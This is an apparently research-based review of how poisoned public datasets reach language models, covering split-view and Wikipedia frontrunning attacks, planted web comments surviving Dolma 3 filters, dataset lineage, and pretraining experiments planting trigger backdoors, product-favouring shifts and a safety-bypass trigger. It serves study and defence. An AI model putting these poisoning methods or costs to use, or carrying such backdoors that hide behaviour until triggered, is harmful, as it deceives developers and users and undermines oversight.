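# Poisoned public datasets and the language models trained on them

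## What a poisoned public dataset is and how it reaches a language model

Data poisoning means deliberately placing samples in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they do from text. Developers take much of that text from public datasets, which are released for others to download and train on, either as files or as lists of web addresses. The sharing site Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 of them, according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The larger ones are too big for anyone to read, so an attacker who gets samples into one can hope to change models they have no direct access to, perhaps making them more favorable to a company, ruder to some users or more likely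 to reveal private data.

### How developers build a model, and from what

Developers train language models in stages, with different data at each. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data for every stage, which few developers do. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge corpus. It can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) used Dolma 3 Mix for this stage, which contains about six trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs and other sources. Two much shorter training runs on more selective text follow.

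Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with good answers. The version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary chat was fine-tuned on the Dolci Instruct SFT dataset. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe, reports that it contains 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 of those, or one in seven, come from WildChat, an older public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

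Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. For this stage, Olmo 3 uses Dolci Instruct DPO, a dataset of about 150,000 pairs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's guide to attacks on machine learning, describes an older method in which developers first use human comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Olmo 3 also finishes with reinforcement learning, on another public dataset. Developers use the term "post-training" for all the steps that turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

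The difference in size between these datasets matters a good deal to an attacker. If someone plants 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each in Dolma 3 Mix, the poison rate (the poisoned share of the training data) is roughly 0.00002% of tokens. If 1,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs are planted, the rate is about 0.7% of samples. Studies report the rate in either unit, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the unit is given.

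One dataset can reach many models. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists versions of one fine-tuning mixture, Tulu 3, as training data for OLMo 2 models of two sizes and a variant of Meta's Llama 3. Mixtures also contain other datasets, as Dolci contains WildChat, so a developer may train on samples from a dataset they never specifically chose.

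### What counts as poisoning

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. Deleting samples could also work, though Fendley and colleagues found that researchers have hardly studied it. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. With a poisoned public dataset, the victim does the training, so the attacker has to guess how it will be done.

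A lot of bad data gets into datasets without an attacker. NIST leaves such accidents out of its scope, but the distinction between accident and poisoning depends on intent rather than on the text. A thousand abusive comments have the same effect on training whether bored teenagers or a hired team wrote them. Intent matters more for detection, because an attacker can choose samples that seem harmless and concentrate them on one subject.

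Test questions can also leak into training data, which is a different problem from poisoning. A model that has already seen a benchmark, a standard test of ability, will score higher on it than it should. Ettinger and colleagues point out that where the training data contained the test, rewards unrelated to correct answers could raise a model's score as much as rewards for correct answers. They released a tool for finding such overlaps. Leakage makes the test a poor measure of the model's ability, but it doesn't install a behaviour as poisoning does, and a search for copied test questions would miss most poison.

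In practice, poisoned training data is most often confused with planted text that a chatbot reads while it answers. NIST treats control over training data and control over such "resources" (web pages, documents) as separate capabilities, and calls planting instructions in these resources indirect prompt injection. A planted page normally stops influencing answers once it disappears. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, poisoned training data can keep shaping a model after the data is out of reach. A chatbot with web search might repeat a planted claim by either route, and it is often impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

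### Three positions for an attacker

The attacker can publish a poisoned dataset. MITRE's ATLAS used to have a separate entry for this, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, which covered both new datasets and poisoned versions of existing open ones. The July 2026 release moved it into a broader entry on poisoned "artifacts", which also covers models and tools for AI agents and has a sub-entry for datasets with manipulated samples, labels, annotations or metadata.

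MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a staged attack or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE rates publishing poisoned datasets as "Demonstrated", and both publishing poisoned models and training data poisoning in general as "Realized". So as of mid-2026, the catalogue seems to contain no real incident that began with the release of a poisoned dataset. This is somewhat reassuring, though an attack that nobody noticed would not be in the catalogue.

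An attacker who publishes a dataset controls every sample and the description on the download page, but has to find users. MITRE describes attackers who build a credible record of legitimate projects and downloads, and others who release a clean version, wait for people to adopt it and then push a malicious update. Another risk is an altered copy of a popular dataset. *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a blog post from the early period of chatbots, describes choosing a fine-tuning dataset because it was the most popular one on Hugging Face, without reading its 50,000-odd examples. The post asks what would stop a stranger from altering that dataset and uploading the result as an improved edition.

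An attacker can also contribute to a dataset that somebody else runs, which avoids having to build a dataset and its reputation. MITRE's *Data* entry notes that an attacker might change the labels produced by outside services that developers hire to annotate examples. NIST notes that developers may deliberately gather data from large numbers of people for fine-tuning and preference training. The contributor may also be a model. Developers often have one model, the teacher, write training data for another, the student, and *I'm worried about adversarial training data* raises the possibility that a single popular teacher, once poisoned, could spread its planted answers into many datasets. Contributors inherit the trust that users place in the dataset, but they control only part of the data, and a curator may compare their work with other people's.

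The remaining option, which doesn't require anyone's trust, is to plant text on the open web and wait for dataset builders to collect it. The same blog post lists the sources of the training data for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. Two filtered versions of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, made up 82%, and smaller shares came from GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, where the public writes the content. NIST adds that if a dataset consists of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content that later downloaders receive. But the attacker has little control over what happens to planted text, because developers filter, deduplicate and sample web pages before training. Olmo 3's developers cleaned their sources into a pool of nine trillion tokens and drew a six-trillion-token mix from it, a step that can leave out a document or repeat it several times.

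### Backdoors and untriggered shifts

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The attacker puts the trigger into some training samples and pairs it with the response they want. The trained model then behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger. Early attacks used fixed words as triggers, while later ones, as Fendley and colleagues describe, have used less tangible cues such as a sentence's grammatical form. Because the trigger has to be in the prompt, a backdoor generally requires some influence over how people use the model as well as over its training data.

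An untriggered shift has no cue, so everyone who raises the topic gets the changed answer. Fendley and colleagues write a trigger as a function *T* that turns an input *x* into an altered input *T*(*x*). A shift is then the special case *T*(*x*) = *x*, which they call the identity trigger. The attacker still has to choose which inputs to affect, for instance every prompt about some political issue.

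Shifts suit a dataset that looks carefully curated, because they can survive a review of individual samples. If 500 of a dataset's 50,000 questions and answers concern one airline, and all 500 are mildly favourable, a reviewer who read them all might find none to delete, since a satisfied passenger could have written any of the answers. In a backdoored dataset, by contrast, the poisoned samples share a cue and an unusual response that a reviewer or a program could find. Researchers who study classifiers call poisoned samples "clean-label" if a human judge would consider them correctly labelled. Opinions often have no incorrect label to spot, so the evidence is in the proportions of the dataset, and a reviewer needs some idea of what those proportions should have been to recognise it.

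Once the model is in use, however, a shift is easier to notice than a backdoor, because any user can run into it by asking about the right subject, while a backdoor stays hidden from anyone who lacks the trigger. A shift is harder to prove than to notice. The natural comparison is with a clean baseline, the same model trained in the same way without the poison, which rarely exists outside a laboratory. NIST describes a similar difficulty with older systems, where poisoning that reduces a classifier's overall accuracy is usually detectable from its accuracy figures, but attacks on a narrow target are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

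### What "gradual" can mean

Writers on poisoning speak of gradual effects in at least three senses, and these can come apart.

The effect may grow with the amount of poison. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes a small experiment that fine-tuned GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, on 51,760 question-and-answer pairs plus some number of copies of one answer promoting a made-up product. With ten copies, the model did not promote the product consistently. With a hundred, about 0.2% of samples, it promoted the product in reply to the planted question, rewordings of it and some unrelated requests. Researchers try to plot how the effect changes with the amount of poison, but a handful of sample conversations is too few to show the shape of that curve between ten and a hundred copies.

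The effect may also build up during a single training run, as the model is trained on more of the poisoned samples. Researchers can track this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Later training on clean data may weaken the behaviour, which is why Fendley and colleagues treat persistence as a separate property of an attack.

Finally, poison may accumulate over successive releases of a dataset. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security company's explainer, calls this "slow-drip" poisoning, with each change small enough to get through review. The explainer describes the tactic but doesn't measure it, and there is much less evidence for this sense than for the other two. Poison that builds up slowly in the dataset could still affect models suddenly. A developer who downloads only the fifth release gets all the accumulated poison at once, and if the behaviour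 appears only above some threshold, models trained on the first four releases might not show it at all.

### From worm signatures to language models

The first known poisoning attack, according to NIST, dates from 2006. Its designers fed fake network traffic to a program that was learning to recognise computer worms, which made it learn useless signatures. Other researchers soon trained spam filters on spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to block legitimate messages. Both attacks only made a classifier worse. Backdoor attacks on deep neural networks began in 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images so that an image classifier would misread signs with those stickers. By 2020 others had planted backdoors in language models, at first to make them misclassify text. Later attacks changed the text the models wrote. In 2025 a team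 from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size it tried.

### The kinds of evidence

A poisoned dataset matters only if the poisoned samples get in, change the model and escape notice, and no single research method covers all of that. Measurements of data pipelines show how much planted text could enter a dataset and survive its filters, but not whether a model would learn anything from it. In controlled training experiments, researchers insert the poison themselves, train a model, and compare the result with a clean baseline. The usual measure is attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. These experiments provide the best evidence that poison causes a behaviour, but their percentages are not directly comparable because each study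 defines its own test and most use models much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers also use mathematical models to estimate the effects of poison at untested doses and model sizes, where the assumptions behind those estimates may not hold.

Tests of detection cover both dataset audits, which check the data's content or origin before training, and model audits, which look for planted behaviour afterwards. The main measures of a dataset audit are its true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Even a 1% false positive rate means about 21,000 false alarms on 2.1 million mostly clean examples. Researchers must know where the poison is to compute either rate, so nearly all these tests use poison that they planted themselves. Only observation of real datasets and deployed chatbots can show whether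 anyone has poisoned a dataset outside a laboratory. Such observations are the hardest evidence to interpret because outsiders seldom know what text went into a commercial model.

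## Measurements of how planted text enters public datasets

Most research on data poisoning assumes that an attacker can change the training data, and studies the consequences. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted hundreds of such papers in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, and asked whether an outsider could get samples into a dataset at all. They examined ten popular image datasets and Wikipedia, and found two ways to do it. An attacker can change the content after the maintainer has looked at it, or just before a public copy is released, too late for anyone to correct it.

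### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

Maintainers release some datasets only as lists of web addresses because the files would be too large or too legally risky to share. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with captions. Outsiders can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but anyone who buys an expired domain can change the images there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

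"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports lookups of every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022, and checks of which expired domains were for sale. By spending $1,000 on these domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) cost no more than $60. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

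Buying a lapsed domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download from that domain. The team bought six domains per dataset, returned error messages instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. Even so, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months, any of which they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now showed different images. They found only one, which belonged to a domain speculator who was displaying advertisements.

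These figures concern images and apply only partly to language models. Common Crawl and Wikipedia, two of the main sources of pretraining text, distribute fixed snapshots, which someone who buys an expired domain can't alter later.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the complete copies, or snapshots, that it publishes. The English edition had two a month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures the edit first, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers call an attack that exploits this "frontrunning". Copying the English edition took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so they could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied.

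"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated, without editing any articles, how many planted edits would end up in a Wikipedia snapshot. It combined predictions of when each article would be copied with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors had undone past changes. A planted edit fails if it comes after the copy or if someone reverts it before the copy, so an attacker has to balance the two risks. With the best timing, edits to 6.5% of English articles would have ended up in the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict. The highest figure for any language was 25.3%.

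The 6.5% estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing, but nearly all its other assumptions favor the attacker. An attacker working at that scale would run into blocked accounts and limits on editing speed, as the paper acknowledges. A small number of chosen articles seems a more realistic target.

### Checksums and delays

Maintainers can protect address lists with an old method, publishing a cryptographic hash of each file alongside its address. The hash is a type of checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's download program recomputes the code and discards any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

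Hashes have given only partial protection. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper first circulated had none. Two older face datasets had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them. Enforcing hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the 2018 originals. Ordinary resizing and re-encoding probably explain most of the mismatches, but a user who enforced the hashes would lose all of those images along with any poison. LAION-400M made its hashes optional because many users would prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

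The committee that reviewed the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections.

For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order over a full day, which by their estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, each snapshot could be delayed to give trusted editors time to make corrections. Based on past records, editors would catch 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither measure would stop a subtle edit that no editor thinks to undo.

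### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but it is now a very small part of most corpora. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. If someone poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, the poisoned pages would make up about 0.004% of those documents. Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues looked at public comment sections, which are found across much of the web.

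They estimate the chance that a comment planted on a random page ends up in a training corpus as the product of three probabilities. The page must accept comments, the comment must still be there when a program turns the page into plain text, and the page must then survive filtering. Each probability assumes that the comment got through the previous step. To measure the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. The results were 0.719 and 0.055:

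0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The last of these figures results from three filters, which would reduce a million crawled pages roughly as follows.

| Step | Share that survives | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

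In the 2025 experiment by Anthropic and its partners, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would therefore have to try 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. The attacker can skip the approximately 97% of those pages that have no comments, which leaves around 6,300 comments to post. Graf and colleagues give the overall chance as 0.15% instead of 0.13% in their introduction, which would lower the total to about 167,000 pages and make little practical difference.

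Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The 0.13% is a ceiling, since reaching it would require posting on every page that accepts comments. It is also a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters later remove, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the collection. The poisoned share of what remained after filtering would be higher than 0.13%.

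### What the filters look for

First, a program called Resiliparse extracts the main text from the page's HTML, dropping menus and other standard page elements. It sometimes drops comments too, and it removed about 28% of the planted ones.

The rule-based filters then remove pages that come from blocked addresses or have an unsuitable length, odd word lengths, too many symbols or a lot of repetition. The language filter keeps a page only if a small classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. Finally, each page has to score above a threshold, which depends on its topic, on a quality classifier. Developers usually train such classifiers to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or seems educational. The team also ran a filter for duplicate documents, which made no difference, presumably because two different pages with the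 same comment are still different documents.

Developers built all of these filters to remove junk. Each one judges the whole page, and a 37-word comment barely changes a long article. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the same pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise comments repeatedly, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate hardly improved, most likely because the surrounding page decides the outcome. Careful wording therefore helps an attacker little, and a comment can pass without it. One comment that passed said that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the quality classifier gave its page a score about 300 times the threshold for the page's topic.

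The paper suggests several remedies. Extraction programs could strip out comments or filter them separately, and developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Developers could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added user text as riskier. Site owners could require an account or limit how fast people post. WordPress, a popular system for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its defaults would help considerably. Nobody has yet measured how well these remedies work against planted comments or how much useful discussion they would remove.

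### Advertisements

An attacker who pays to advertise on thousands of sites may not get any text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch advertisements.

A crawler that does run scripts would also collect little advertising text. The team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, and about three quarters of the ad slots filled with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text within the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds of that text was suggested topics from Google, and the rest was stray code. The study left out sponsored articles and banners that a site sells directly,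 so it rules out only automated advertising, which an attacker could have bought at scale without each site's approval.

### What survives rephrasing

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

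Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters, planted to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and text that repeated a question word for word survived in 1.0%. When the planted text paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time.

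Rephrasing seems to be a fairly good defence against backdoors triggered by an odd string, but a poor one against shifts that need no trigger. A paraphrasing model is supposed to discard noise and keep the meaning, which includes any biased opinion written in fluent prose. For this reason, Graf and colleagues used comparative claims in their own training runs. However, the test covered only one paraphrasing model and one prompt, and a trigger made of ordinary words might survive rephrasing better than the one tested.

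### How far off the estimate could be

The largest doubt is whether the planted comments would appear on real websites. Graf and colleagues posted none there, for ethical reasons. They tested posting on their own WordPress installation, whose default settings allowed anonymous comments, and otherwise replaced text in saved pages. The estimate therefore assumes that a planted comment gets past any login, spam filter or moderator a site has.

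Login requirements alone could make the attack considerably harder. In a separate count, the team found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, had forms open to people without an account. The size of that count doesn't match the sample described in the main text, so the share is only a rough guide. If the attacker can use only those pages, and comments on them survive at the same rate, the overall chance falls to about 0.03% and the attacker has to try around 820,000 pages to plant 250 documents. That is still within the range of 100,000 to a million pages that the team considers feasible for automated posting. Spam filters and moderators would raise the number further, by an unknown amount.

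The other limits could make the estimate too high or too low. Commercial developers don't publish their filters, so survival rates may be quite different from those under Dolma 3's public filters. Large companies also run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages than Common Crawl does. The calculation assumes that the attacker picks pages at random. An attacker who chose pages likely to pass the filters would need fewer, and could run the filters beforehand if the pipeline were open like Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues think smaller languages may be easier targets because there is less competing text, which fits with what Carlini's team found for the smaller Wikipedias.

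### Datasets made from other datasets

Poison in one dataset can spread to others without further effort by the attacker. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the largest image datasets whole and mostly used smaller collections drawn from them. Developers routinely reuse fine-tuning data too. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares post-training datasets, notes that most new open datasets are made by rewording existing samples, merging existing datasets, or having a stronger model write new answers.

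In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped these connections. They began with 83 popular datasets and had language models read the download pages, papers and blog posts about each one to identify its sources, then do the same for those sources. People reviewed the uncertain cases. They found 971 links among 430 datasets. Mathematics datasets had the longest chains of sources, at nearly three generations on average, compared with about one for general-purpose data. One set of competition problems fed directly into 19 other datasets, while FLAN, the most reused general dataset, fed into seven.

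Leaked test questions give some idea of how samples pass from one dataset into others built from it. Li and colleagues found about 79% of Omni-Math, a benchmark of olympiad problems, in one training dataset and 58% in another. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, had taken samples from both and contained 38% of the benchmark, even though its developers had never added Omni-Math themselves.

Poison could presumably spread in the same way, but test questions are especially likely to spread because they are good mathematics problems that curators want to keep. Developers also tend to keep a dataset's questions when they rework it and have a new teacher model write the answers. This might remove poison in an answer, while a slanted question would carry over to the next dataset. The rephrasing results suggest that claims can survive machine rewriting, but they come from simple paraphrases of web pages,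 not from a teacher model writing new answers.

### How well people record origins

If someone found poison in a widely used dataset, they would then need to find everything made from it. The family tree helps only where developers have named their sources. Li and colleagues describe most of the connections as undocumented, and their method can't recover a source that a dataset's creator has left out or hidden, as an attacker would have good reason to do.

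Records of where data came from get worse further along the supply chain. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected about 152,000 models from Hugging Face, excluding those with no likes unless a better-known model was based on them. They could link only about 40,000, or 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even after counting the datasets named by each model's ancestors. They were mainly studying licensing, and found that when a dataset came with a proper licence and copyright notice, 27.6% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.8% of applications kept the equivalent notice from a model. These notices identify who made the data, so losing them also makes poison harder to trace.

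Public datasets often lack even basic descriptions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) counted 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, of which 10.2% had a language listed and 12.9% a task. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset pages usually describe the samples and give their number, but seldom include much about how they were collected. Some details were common on sites that request them in a form and almost absent elsewhere. This suggests that a hub could get better records of origin by adding a field for them, though it would still depend on people being honest.

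### What hubs scan for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone changes a repository. It also looks for passwords and other secrets, and for dangerous files in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face also lists scanners from two outside companies. Its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes a search for malicious behaviour in model files, and Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle and similar formats. In October 2025, the malware-checking service VirusTotal announced that its results would also appear on the site, for both datasets and models (VirusTotal, 2025).

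These tools protect the computer that opens the file. VirusTotal mentions data poisoning among the risks that prompted the partnership, but the tools it describes examine code and file formats. A file with 500 flattering answers about an airline contains no code, so it would pass as safe, even though "safe" doesn't cover the content.

### What official guidance asks of curators

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the FBI and agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. It draws heavily on the measurements by Carlini's team, including the $60 and 6.5% figures. The document sets out best practices and has no legal force of its own.

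The guidance recommends that anyone who curates a list of web addresses attach a hash to every item, download the content again periodically to check for changes, and remove or flag anything that has changed for the worse. Users should check the hashes and discard whatever fails. Sites that publish snapshots should copy pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. The guidance also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision digitally, which would at least show afterwards who had introduced a bad sample. Two years after the warning, it still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times, although its writers may simply have repeated the original study.

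Hashes and signatures establish that data hasn't changed since somebody approved it. Data that was already poisoned by then still passes these checks and reaches every user. To address this, the NSA asks curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. This seems very hard to do for trillions of tokens, and the NSA more or less concedes the point in its guidance by saying that it is impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods.

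The guidance says that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from natural shifts in the data it receives, and that an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. This rule is reasonable for crude attacks, but it could lead an operator to dismiss the "slow-drip" poisoning that Vectra AI describes.

The NSA is most pessimistic about data crawled from the open web, where there is no trusted curator and no original version to hash. It suggests trusting a sample only if it appears on many different sites. This would force an attacker to reach more sites, but it would also discard much legitimate text that appears only once. The agency advises organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists, which, taken literally, would rule out nearly all of Dolma 3 for them.

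## Experiments that train models from scratch on poisoned text

How useful it is for an attacker to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus depends on what a model learns from them. The most direct test is to train a new model from scratch on the poisoned corpus and compare it with a clean baseline. This test also includes the billions of tokens of clean text that dilute the poison and the post-training that may gradually remove the planted behaviour, both of which might protect a real model.

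Much of the earlier research relied on fine-tuning, which costs less than training from scratch. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", for example, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data. A behaviour that a model learns late, from concentrated data, may be easier or harder to remove than one it learns from scattered documents during pretraining.

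Training from scratch takes a lot of computing, and each new dose, model size or planted behaviour requires another model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, needed four and a half days on 16 high-end Nvidia processors to pretrain one model with four billion parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so this is a "4B" model. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in several of these studies, says earlier work on poisoning tended to be small because of the computing required. The experiments in this section are still small by commercial standards, and the largest model in them has 13 billion parameters.

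### From poisoned corpus to finished chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant poison in a pretraining corpus and test whether it still affected the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a predecessor of Dolma 3. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, placing the poisoned documents at random in the corpus. These documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. The team then post-trained every model on clean data, first fine-tuning it for helpfulness and safety and then applying preference training. They counted an effect as persistent if they could still measure it after both steps.

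They planted four behaviours, each in separate models. One was a backdoor that made the model answer with gibberish when the trigger appeared. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was above 100. This means roughly that a second model gave the average token less than a 1% chance. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, even after post-training. Their answers to other prompts were indistinguishable from those of clean models, so ordinary quality tests would probably miss the backdoor.

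Since this was their most effective attack, Zhang and colleagues also used it to look for the lowest poison rate that works. A rate of 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training, but they found no clear effect at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about as much text as eight novels.

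Another of the four behaviours was a shift in the model's answers that needed no trigger. The researchers created 50 comparisons between rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. They chose which product to favour at random, but for the factual comparisons they always favoured the false answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers for both sides. The researchers put 40 into the poison and kept ten for testing. Poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted side on the test questions, for both products and facts. One 7B model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

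However, the main test compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two prepared answers, not the text it wrote. The attack counted as successful if the planted answer was even slightly more probable, so a model could meet this criterion and still give a balanced reply in conversation. The sample about Texas shows that the attack can also affect what a model writes, but not how often it does.

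The team also taught models to repeat a user's prompt on cue, and this effect persisted too. The remaining attack failed.

### The attempt to undo safety training

For this attack, the poisoned documents showed an assistant obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger. The aim was a model that, after safety training, would refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. But after post-training, a safety classifier did not consistently flag more unsafe answers from the poisoned models than from clean ones, even with the trigger.

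Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that safety training did not remove their backdoors. The difference may arise because they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. The weakness of Zhang and colleagues' models may also explain it. The trigger did change these models' answers, which often became incoherent, with hints of harmful content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to write coherent harmful answers when triggered. If so, a more capable model might learn to write them.

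The models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models. The 7B version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained one. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss small enough for their models to be reasonable stand-ins. The loss looks larger given that random guessing would score about 34% on the same tests.

The dose of 0.1% is also hard to achieve in a modern corpus. Zhang and colleagues thought it practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the OLMo data, so an attacker who altered as much of Wikipedia as Carlini's team estimated one could alter would control about 0.27% of the corpus. But Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is far smaller. Dolma 3 Mix has six trillion tokens, so an attacker would need six billion poisoned tokens to reach 0.1%. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is some 120 million planted comments that would have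 to survive filtering. If an attack required a fixed percentage of the corpus, the growth of training data would make it considerably harder.

### Why 250 documents worked and 100 did not

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. This experiment by Anthropic and its partners produced the figure of 250 documents. The researchers trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. The 13B model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the 600M model. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.

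This gave eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the corpus, and they ran every setup three times with different random settings, producing 72 models. The planted behaviour was again gibberish in response to a trigger. They measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to 300 ordinary excerpts. The text was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50.

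With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model (600M) and 0.00016% for the largest (13B). The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though its poison rate was more than 20 times lower.

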